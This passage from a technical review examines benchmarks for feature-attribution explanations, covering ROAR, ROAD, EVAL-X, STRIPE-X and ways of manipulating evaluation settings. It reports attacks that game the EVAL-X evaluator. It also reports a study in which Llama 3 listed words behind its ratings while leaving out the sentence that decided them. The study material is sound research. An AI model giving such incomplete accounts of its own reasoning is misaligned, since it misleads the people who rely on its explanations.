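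The fill is also close enough to a real photograph that Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. They justified this by comparing how different versions of the test ranked the eight methods. One comparison was between removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first, and the other was between testing with and without retraining. A rank correlation of 1 means full agreement:

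| Comparison | CIFAR-10, average colour | CIFAR-10, ROAD's fill | Food-101, average colour | Food-101, ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Highest first and lowest first, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and not retrained, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and not retrained, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

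There is a good case for skipping retraining on both datasets. Scoring one method on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds with ROAR, which retrains the model, and 33 seconds with ROAD, which runs the original network. Without retraining, the model also can't keep its score up by learning to use a redundant feature in place of the removed pixels.

The claim that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree has weaker support. On CIFAR-10 the agreement went from none to moderate, but on Food-101, without retraining, it disappeared. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and attribute it to accuracy curves so close together that small differences change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but poor at finding important ones.

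### Blurring the map

Agreement between removal orders would not prove that ROAD is right, because both orders could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias. They took finished saliency maps and either blurred them or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation has access to the model or the image, so by the data processing inequality, neither can add information about the model.

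The scores still improved in most of the 81 comparisons Song and colleagues made, which covered three datasets, nine maps and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The other operation improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear change.

Some of the gains may well arise because blurring makes a noisy map more accurate without adding information, much as averaging several readings from a poor thermometer does. But this cannot explain the difference between two random controls in their test on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. One control removed random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. After retraining, accuracy with half the image missing was 71.0% for the scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% missing,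 it was 62.0% and 5.3%.

Neither random pixels nor a random rectangle uses any information about the model. Removing the rectangle lowers accuracy more because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing bird. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which also remove solid regions. The lowest accuracy for any method on Birdsnap in the original study was 5.2%, about the same as for a random rectangle on CUB-200. The datasets and training differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a random rectangle would have been a much harder control to beat than random pixels.

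Song and colleagues found that even without any blurring, the smoothness of a map explained 82 to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores between methods. They ask researchers to report total variation, a measure of how much a map changes from pixel to pixel, so that readers can see when a map may have scored higher because it was smoother. They do not recommend abandoning either benchmark.

### Negative scores and recent use

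Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why basic methods lose to random rankings in ROAR. Suppose a classifier treats wheels as weak evidence for "car" and strong evidence for "lorry". In a photograph of a car, the wheels may get a negative score because they favour "lorry". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes the wheels from lorries and leaves them on cars. In the altered dataset, wheels perfectly identify cars, and the new network learns to use them.

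Cai and colleagues reproduced the poor results of the basic methods and tried several repairs. One repair ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which produces the same ranking, lifted the basic methods slightly above random. Keeping the sign therefore hurts the basic methods, but it explains little of the much larger gap between them and SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

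Cai and colleagues prefer a repair that keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains only the last layer of the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, it runs about 100 times faster than keep and retrain, and the retrained model stays closer to the one being explained. But when pixels are kept, information that leaks through the mask can raise a method's score, and freezing the earlier layers may limit this effect but not prevent it. They also cite as support for their tests that integrated gradients ranked first on three small datasets, as they expected from its theory. This is weak support, because a benchmark should be able to produce results that contradict the theory. Theirs did so on ImageNet with a transformer, where integrated gradients did no better than random.

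Researchers still use ROAR as a stricter check than removing pixels without retraining. Sarpong and Commey call it one of the more defensible criteria, though computationally demanding. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% after its method removed half the pixels, the steepest fall in the comparison, and concludes that the method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions. The accuracy curve alone cannot support that conclusion, because a random rectangle can also cause a steep fall.

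Recent users of ROAD tend to be more cautious. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) applied it to nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, to complement deletion and insertion, and states that ROAD reduces some artefacts of removal without eliminating them all. The nine methods ranked the same under both removal orders, unlike on Food-101. For vision transformers, Poolpol and colleagues prefer to drop patches from the network's attention computation, so there are no missing pixels to fill in.

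Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, tested ROAD against three deliberately empty maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks. The maps were random pixels and two nearly uniform images, and one of the three was the dim map described earlier, which fooled ADCC. ROAD gave all three low scores, but the test did not include a random block, the kind of control most likely to benefit from the bias towards smooth maps. ROAD also depends only on how a map ranks the pixels, so a map that singles out one small region can score the same as one that highlights nearly everything. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, which also penalises large maps.

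## Explanations that encode the prediction in the choice of features

Under ROAR, the outline of the removed pixels can reveal the class by accident. Some attribution methods produce masks that reveal the class because their training rewards it. These methods train a network, called a selector, to pick out the important features of any input in a single pass, which is much faster than running LIME or SHAP on each input. Chen and colleagues introduced L2X, one of the best-known examples, in 2018, and Yoon and colleagues introduced INVASE soon afterwards.

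### A code shared by two networks

L2X and INVASE train the selector together with a second network, the predictor, which sees only the selected features and has to predict the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write their shared objective as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the selector's choice of features, $m(x,s)$ is the input with all other features masked, and $R(s)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. INVASE uses the penalty, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. The idea is that the predictor can succeed with few features only if the selector picks informative ones.

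An easier solution is for the selector, which sees the whole image, to classify the image itself and encode the answer in the position of a pixel. Selecting a pixel in one corner might mean "3" and selecting its neighbour "7". The predictor trains alongside the selector and learns this code, so the pixel's value doesn't matter.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the choice of a single pixel can encode 784 different messages, and only ten are needed to identify the digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under the penalty selects at most one feature. If the label is uncertain, the selector can also encode its confidence, and selecting up to two pixels allows more than 300,000 different messages.

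L2X did this in practice. When Jethani and colleagues limited it to one pixel per image, its predictor classified 96.0% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given every pixel.

Methods that extract words from text can fail in the same way. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a selector that highlights a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 paper on such methods, says the design guarantees that text outside the selection contributes nothing to the prediction, and describes this as an advantage. This is true of the predictor, which never sees that text, but the selector reads the whole review, and any word in it can affect which words are highlighted. The paper also discusses a related failure called degeneration, in which the predictor learns trivial patterns in the selected words, and traces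 it to spurious correlations.

A less obvious kind of encoding leaves out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best guide if a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then leave troponin out. The predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives, but a doctor reading the explanation would not know that troponin had mattered.

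Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 features. The eleventh acted as a switch: its sign determined which of the others set the label, so it mattered for every input. INVASE selected the switch for only 38 to 47% of inputs, and L2X for 24 to 62%. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) ran similar tests in *Hide&Seek* and found selection rates of about 51% for INVASE and 58% for L2X. They prove that if the two settings of a switch are equally common, a jointly trained method can leave it out at least half the time without losing accuracy. Correcting this one error by hand raised the share of important features that INVASE found from between 83 and 90% to at least 99.8%.

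### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which scores explanations with an evaluator model that has trained on random masks. If $r$ is a mask that keeps or hides each feature on the toss of a coin, the evaluator learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

These masks are unrelated to the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from the mask. An ideal evaluator outputs the probability of each label given only the values of the visible features. The tester shows the evaluator the features that a method selected and measures its accuracy. If the method's own predictor does well on those features and the evaluator does badly, the choice of features probably encoded the label. ROAR lacks this safeguard because it trains new models on the method's own masks.

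REAL-X is an attribution method based on the same idea. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector then learns to choose a small set of features from which that predictor can recover the label. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which optimises in the same way but trains the two networks jointly. On MNIST, they gave each method the fewest pixels that kept its accuracy within 5% of the full network's:

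| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluator did little better than guess when it saw only the single pixel that L2X selected. It was trained with coin-toss masks, which almost always leave more than 350 pixels visible, so a single pixel is an unfamiliar input. However, even a perfect evaluator could not distinguish ten digits by the value of one pixel. The result for INVASE is weaker evidence of encoding, because INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. The comparison also favours REAL-X, because its predictor has the same training objective as the evaluator. But REAL-X did select the switch for every input in the artificial data, and that evidence doesn't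 depend on EVAL-X.

Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on chest X-rays that showed either a normal or an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor classified 75.0% of images correctly, but the evaluator classified only 54.0% correctly from the same selections. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. REAL-X tended to mark the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The rankings are good evidence that the selected regions contain medical information, but they measure something closer to plausibility than faithfulness, because the radiologists could not tell what any network had relied on.

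### An attack on EVAL-X

Besides the wrapper that exploited ERASER, Hsia and colleagues devised two ways to exploit EVAL-X. They used a BERT film-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy. Jethani and colleagues had said that encoding should sharply reduce accuracy under the evaluator, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean a drop of more than 10%.

Their simpler attack counts words and uses no information about the classifier except its predicted label. For each token in a review, it divides the token's frequency in training reviews of the predicted class by its frequency in the other training reviews, then highlights the tokens with the highest ratios.

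| Tokens highlighted | Evaluator accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Ten tokens were therefore enough to escape detection on average. But accuracy with ten tokens varied by about 5 points between the five evaluators that Hsia and colleagues trained, so some of them may have detected the attack.

The other attack queries the evaluator, trying the words of a review until one makes it output the desired label. A single word then gives the evaluator the same accuracy as the classifier. An attacker without access to the evaluator can train copies of it on the same data and let them vote. With four copies, the evaluator's accuracy was 84.0% for one token, 80.0% for ten and 91.0% for 100. Hsia and colleagues count this version as a success for 50 or more tokens. By their 10% rule, the single token should count too, because the classifier's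 label recovered from that token was correct only 89.0% of the time.

The query attack is clearly an exploit, because it may pick any word that the evaluator happens to give too much weight. The word-counting attack is harder to judge. A word such as "superb" is real evidence that a review is positive. A naive Bayes classifier combines this kind of evidence, so the highlighted words would explain its prediction fairly faithfully. They also predict the label, which is what EVAL-X tests.

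The attack shows that a high EVAL-X score is not evidence of how the classifier makes its predictions. Another classifier that made the same predictions from the length of each review would get the same highlights and the same score.

The choice of which words to highlight can also reveal more about the classifier's prediction than the words themselves do. In the review "A dull first hour and a superb finale", the counting method would highlight "superb" if the classifier had rated the review positive and "dull" if it had rated it negative. Both words are real evidence, but a reader who knows how the method works can tell the rating from which one it highlighted.

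### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this distinction into a formal definition. For each input, a method selects a set of features $v$, and the reader sees both the selection and the values $x_v$. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selected exactly the set $v$ and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some of the selections and values that it produces,

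$$q(y\mid x_v,\,E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of the label given only the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also conditions on the fact that the method selected those features. If the two sides are always equal, the selection gives no information about the label beyond what the values give.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c=0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. One possible explanation shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, but never shows $c$.

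Suppose the method shows $a=1$. Given this value alone, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because $a$ matches the label 90% of the time when $c=1$ and 50% of the time when $c=0$. But the method shows $a$ only when $c=1$, so a reader who knows this can raise the probability to 0.9. The explanation is therefore encoding, because it shows real evidence but hides $c$, which determined what evidence to show. The selector that hid the troponin result did the same.

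The EVAL-X score in this example is the average logarithm of the probability that an ideal evaluator gives to the correct label. A perfect score is 0, and guessing between two equally common labels scores −0.69. For the encoding explanation, the evaluator gives probability 0.7 to the label that matches the visible bit, which is correct 90% of the time:

$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44$$

An explanation that always shows $a$ gets the same probabilities from the evaluator, but the visible bit matches the label only 70% of the time.

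| Explanation | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c=1$, otherwise $b$ | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 |
| $c$ with $a$ if $c=1$, otherwise $c$ with $b$ | No | −0.33 |

The evaluator stays at 0.7 because it has no access to the code. But the encoding explanation still gains because it uses $c$ to find the more useful bit.

### What EVAL-X and ROAR can detect

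Puli and colleagues call a benchmark a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the highest possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

EVAL-X is provably a weak detector. An explanation reaches the maximum score only if, for every input, the visible values predict the label as well as the full input does. The choice of features then adds no information about the label. In the example, the maximum is −0.33, and reaching it requires showing $c$. EVAL-X is not a strong detector, because the encoding explanation scores higher than two non-encoding ones.

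The theorem covers only the maximum score, so it is compatible with the attacks by Hsia and colleagues. A short explanation often cannot reach the maximum, and an encoding explanation can then score highest. If an explanation may show only one of the three bits, the best possible score is −0.44, and the encoding explanation achieves it.

Hsia and colleagues also measured accuracy and AUROC, a ranking score, while the theorem concerns log-likelihood. In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation lets the evaluator pick the correct label 90% of the time. The full input allows no more than that, so the explanation gets the highest possible accuracy. Puli and colleagues found in their simulations that several encoding explanations matched the best possible accuracy and AUROC. EVAL-X can therefore fail even weak detection when it uses either of these metrics. The 10% rule is looser still,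 because an explanation can pass without matching the best accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator outputs exact probabilities, which a trained network may not do. Puli and colleagues imagine an evaluator that always predicts 1 when given only a certain noise feature and 0 when given only another. An explanation that shows whichever noise feature produces the correct label would get a perfect score. The query attack searches for errors of this kind.

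ROAR is not even a weak detector. In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation selects $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, and ROAR removes the selected bit. A new model trained on $c$ and the remaining bit, which had no effect on the label, does no better than chance. ROAR therefore gives the explanation the best possible score, even though it left out $c$. This failure is separate from the leak through mask outlines, because here the mask carries no information about the label.

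### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' repair, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}_\alpha(e)=\text{EVAL-X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e),\qquad \phi(e)=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v)\big]$$

The term $\phi$ is the average information that the selection gives about the label beyond the visible values, and it is zero only if the explanation is not encoding. For the encoding explanation of the three bits, $\phi$ is about 0.10, so any weight $\alpha$ above about 2.5 places that explanation below both of the weaker non-encoding explanations. Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20 in all their experiments, which would give the encoding explanation a score of about −2.5. If two labels are equally common, no non-encoding explanation can score below −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

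They tested the scores on images made of four patches. The two patches on the left showed a colour, and those on the right each showed a cat or a dog. If the colour was blue, the label depended on the upper animal, and if it was red, on the lower one. Higher is better for all three scores:

| Patches shown | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that sets the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
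| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper colour patch for one label, lower for the other | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The single patch that best predicts the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that sets the label | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked the best explanation first but ranked those two encoding explanations above the fixed patch. Only STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding explanations last.

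Puli and colleagues then ran REAL-X with a limit of one patch. It produced the explanation in the last row of the table for every image, so it was encoding, even though Jethani and colleagues had designed it to prevent that. In a simulation with five features, REAL-X made the corresponding choice for at least 80% of inputs. Its predictor trains on random masks and never learns a code, but its selector can still use the colour to choose which animal to show. In the tests where REAL-X had always selected the switch, it could choose as many features as it needed, so the size limit probably explains the difference.

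The same score can test explanations that a language model writes. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", each followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked Llama 3, an open model from 2024, to rate the sentiment about the movie and list the words behind its answer. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

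On the five most common selections, the explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and a $\phi$ of 0.114, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78. Llama 3 had instructions to include every word it had looked at, but also to use as few words as possible. The second instruction may have caused some of the omissions, as a size limit did for REAL-X. The experiment covers one prompt and one artificial kind of review, so it doesn't show how often newer models encode.

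### The penalty weight and estimation error

Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, the non-encoding one scores higher if $\alpha$ is large enough. But the $\alpha$ required depends on the pair and can be very large. Suppose a method shows $c$ and the deciding bit for 95% of inputs and leaves out $c$ for a random 5%. Its $\phi$ is about 0.00015, and its EVAL-X score is −0.33. With $\alpha = 20$, it easily beats an explanation that always shows $c$. Strong detection requires the opposite order, which happens only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 2,400.

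Few users would want that order, since $c$ alone gives no information about the label and the other explanation is complete 19 times out of 20. Strong detection is therefore a questionable goal when there is very little encoding. A huge weight would also magnify errors in estimating $\phi$. With a weight of 2,400, an error of 0.001 would shift the score by 2.4.

The image test suggests that such errors can be large. If the animal patches always identify the animal, and cats and dogs are equally common, the exact $\phi$ for the last explanation in the table is about 0.22, but the gap between its two scores implies an estimate of about 0.02. The weight of 20 still exposed the encoding, but a smaller weight might not have. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that if $\alpha$ is too small, some encoding explanations get good scores, and if it is too large, an estimation error can ruin the score of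 a non-encoding one.

### Explaining the data or the model

EVAL-X normally trains its evaluator on the true labels, so it measures how well the visible features predict the label in the data. Puli and colleagues note that researchers often do not clearly distinguish between explaining data and explaining a model. To evaluate explanations of a model, the tester can replace the true labels with the model's outputs. The definition of encoding and both scores still apply.

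However, a feature can predict a model's output without the model relying on it. In the earlier ROAR example, two features always equalled the label and the model used only the first. An explanation that always shows the second feature doesn't encode the prediction in its choice of features, and EVAL-X and STRIPE-X would give it the highest possible score. STRIPE-X can rule out one way of exploiting a benchmark, but a good score doesn't establish faithfulness.

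### Explanations that already have the answer

A method can also leak the label without a trained selector. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and many others explain one class at a time, so the user has to choose a class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that if the user chooses the true label, the explanation can leak it.

Suppose a hospital discharge note contains two sentences. The first alone would make readmission 80% likely, the second alone would make it 20% likely, and together they make it 50% likely. A method that explains the true outcome ranks the first sentence higher if the patient was readmitted and the second higher if not. An evaluator given only the top-ranked sentence therefore assigns the true outcome a probability of 80% every time, although the full note supports only 50%.

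Jethani and colleagues prove that such an explanation can predict the label better than the full input does. This cannot happen on average if the method has no access to the true label. Using the model's predicted class instead removes this leak, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. For example, it may omit "denies" from "denies chest pain" because that word counts against the predicted class.

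Their alternative is to credit features for preserving the probabilities of all classes. One version, SHAP-KL, computes Shapley values with the following value for a set of features $s$, where $p$ is the evaluator's output and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$v(s)=-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_s)\big)$$

A word that lowers the risk of readmission now gets credit if it brings the estimate closer to that for the full note.

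Jethani and colleagues tested ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. They showed the evaluator a growing share of the top-ranked features and measured the log-likelihood of the true label. Many of the standard methods, given access to the true label, picked a few features that gave a higher log-likelihood than the full input. SHAP-KL and a faster version of it generally did not. They slightly exceeded the full-input score in some cases on the notes and retinal photographs, and the theorem implies that error in the evaluator was the cause. The standard methods exceeded it by more, which suggests that leakage caused most of their excess.

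When the standard methods explained the predicted class instead, their disadvantage was much less clear. On the heart recordings, REAL-X scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM −0.069. On the retinal photographs, the fast version of SHAP-KL scored −1.400, ahead of integrated gradients at −1.443. On the discharge notes, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL −0.618, with overlapping confidence intervals. Explanations that a benchmark will score should therefore not use true labels. Explaining one fixed class for every input is still reasonable, for instance to find which parts of molecules make them inhibit a bacterium.

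### Hiding the mask from the predictor

A 2026 method returns to joint training but tries to remove the code. L2X and INVASE replace hidden features with zero, so the predictor can easily see which features the selector left out. Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, replaces them with random values $\hat x$ that are typical of each feature. It also gives each feature a weight $m$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no choice:

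$$z=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\hat x$$

The predictor receives only the mixture $z$. In theory, no information can leak through the mask if the weights are all 0 or 1 and the random values fit the visible features. Hide&Seek meets neither condition exactly, because its weights are continuous and it draws each random value independently of the other features. Ellinson and colleagues argue that a code is still much harder to learn than if hidden features were set to zero, because the predictor would have to detect unlikely combinations of values.

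Their results on artificial data support this. Hide&Seek and REAL-X both selected the switch feature for a median of 100% of inputs. Hide&Seek still selected it more than 99% of the time when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9. A typical run of Hide&Seek took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

These tests do not show whether Hide&Seek encodes the prediction under a tight size limit. Random replacements stop the predictor from detecting the mask, but a person who sees the explanation still learns which features the selector chose. REAL-X also passed the switch test, yet it encoded the prediction when it was limited to showing one patch.

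Hide&Seek was less reliable on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where many features were closely related. In the three tests with a switch, it found 87 to 96% of the important features, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but 28 to 39% of the features it selected were irrelevant. In one test without a switch, INVASE found all the important features, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of them.

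## Rankings that change with the evaluator's settings

An evaluator can alter the outcome of a removal test without changing the explanation or the model. The evaluator chooses what replaces the removed pixels, how many to remove at each step, whether to normalise the attributions, and how to summarise the confidence curve, for example by its area or by its correlation with the attributions. Researchers have used many combinations of these settings, and usually nobody can say which is correct.

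### Reliability tests from psychometrics

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies ideas from psychometrics, the field that designs and checks psychological tests, to this problem. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking whether a faithfulness metric is valid requires knowing the right saliency maps. But a valid metric must be reliable, so inconsistent results count against a metric even when the right maps are unknown.

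In their analogy, the network is the person being tested, each saliency method is one test in a battery, and each image is a rater who administers the whole battery. The metric supplies the scores. Tomsett and colleagues looked at three kinds of reliability:

- Inter-rater reliability is high if the metric ranks the methods in the same order on different images.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image.
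- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about the maps of the same method.

They measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance would predict. With only two methods and many images, it is about $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which one method beats the other. A method that wins on 80% of images therefore gives an alpha of 0.36, and one that wins on 90% gives 0.64. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

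Tomsett and colleagues compared an edge detector with four saliency methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance back through the network. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on that dataset. They calculated AOPC over 100 single-pixel removals, starting with the highest-ranked pixels in one version and the lowest-ranked in the other. They also measured faithfulness, the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the effects of changing each pixel alone. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

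The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels removed first and replaced by the average colour. Excluding the edge detector, which had ranked low fairly consistently, lowered it to 0.37, and also using random colours instead of the average lowered it to 0.13. For the faithfulness metric, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18. All of these values are below the usual threshold, but that threshold is strict for this purpose. With two methods, an alpha of 0.48 would mean the better one won on about 85% of images.

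Low alphas matter most to someone who wants to know whether one map is faithful. For a benchmark, which averages over many images, the more serious problem was that the average ranking changed with the settings, even though the averages had very narrow confidence intervals. When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient × input came last, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best.

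The edge detector's success is strong evidence against the lowest-first version of the test. Tomsett and colleagues explain that the detector gives low scores to large patches of uniform colour, and painting over these removes little information. Gradient × input and SHAP were at a disadvantage because they give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the lowest-first test removes those pixels first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its confidence on those images. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, both methods beat random removal.

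Inter-method reliability was mixed, with average correlations between 0.13 and 0.67, and the metrics also disagreed with each other. The two versions of AOPC had a correlation between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the saliency method. Because a high score is good in one version and bad in the other, these positive correlations mean that a method tended to do badly in one version on the images where it did well in the other. A likely reason is that the network loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed first.

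Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and presented their results only as an illustration that such metrics can be unreliable. Researchers are still studying the disagreement between metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines published criteria that rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Searching for favourable settings

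Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how far an evaluator could deliberately exploit the choice of settings. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. On MNIST, when they replaced removed pixels with uniform noise, LRP came last with a score of 25.19, behind KernelSHAP (23.94) and the plain gradient (20.23), where lower is better. When they used blur instead, LRP came first with 19.31, ahead of the plain gradient (22.96) and KernelSHAP (24.87). Both replacements are common in the literature.

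They then treated the choice of settings as an optimisation problem. Let $A$ be the set of settings that other researchers would accept, and let $F(e_m;a)$ be the score of method $m$ under setting $a$, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. To favour method $m$, the evaluator looks for

$$\max_{a\in A}\Big[F(e_m;a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'};a)\Big]$$

Their set $A$ had 18 combinations: three step sizes, three replacements (uniform noise, Gaussian noise and blur), and normalisation on or off. All of them used the area under the curve. Simple rescaling does not change the order of the pixels, so it cannot change this area. Only nine of the combinations may therefore have differed.

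The search worked best on PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, where each of the three methods could win. On ImageNet the plain gradient stayed in first place, although its lead could shrink to less than 1%. The table gives the scores for both datasets, again with lower scores better:

| Dataset | Method favoured | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | None | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
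| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |
| ImageNet | None | 129.61 | 124.93 | 128.72 |
| ImageNet | LRP | 128.02 | 123.93 | 131.97 |
| ImageNet | Plain gradient | 167.14 | 147.56 | 167.74 |
| ImageNet | KernelSHAP | 74.93 | 74.21 | 74.66 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the area seems to grow with the number of steps. On MNIST, three of the published sets of scores are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, as step sizes of 56, 28 and 14 pixels would produce. The same effect probably explains much of the improvement when Wickstrøm and colleagues optimised the score of one method alone, such as LRP's fall from 25.20 to 7.86 on MNIST.

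Some of the wins are narrow. KernelSHAP, for example, beat the plain gradient by 2% on 500 X-rays, and the tables give no confidence intervals. The comparison also included no random ranking or edge detector as a baseline, so it doesn't show whether a favourable setting could make an uninformative map win.

### Averaging ranks over all settings

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed the mean resilience rank, which averages each method's rank over every acceptable setting, so winning under only one setting helps a method little. Across their four datasets, LRP had the best average at 0.29, where 0 is best, followed by KernelSHAP at 0.31 and the plain gradient at 0.41.

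These averages are hard to reconcile with the other results. The plain gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet, yet it came first in all four ImageNet comparisons in the table above. Both can be true only if it came last under most of the remaining settings. In that case, another method could have won on ImageNet, and the search missed it. Otherwise, the averages contain an error.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy also has limits. It requires scoring every method under every setting, which can quickly add up to a lot of computation. Someone must also choose the settings, and a poor choice could make manipulation easier. In their own set, two of the three replacements are noise, so noise has twice the weight of blur. A developer whose method does well with noise could argue for adding a third kind of noise.

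A method's average rank across settings also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method A beats method B under two settings and loses to it under a third. If they are the only two methods, A has the better average rank. If the comparison also includes two methods that come last under the first two settings but fall between B and A under the third, A's ranks are 0, 0 and 3, and B's are 1, 1 and 0, where 0 is the best rank. B then has the better average, although the scores of A and B haven't changed.

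### Trying to identify better settings

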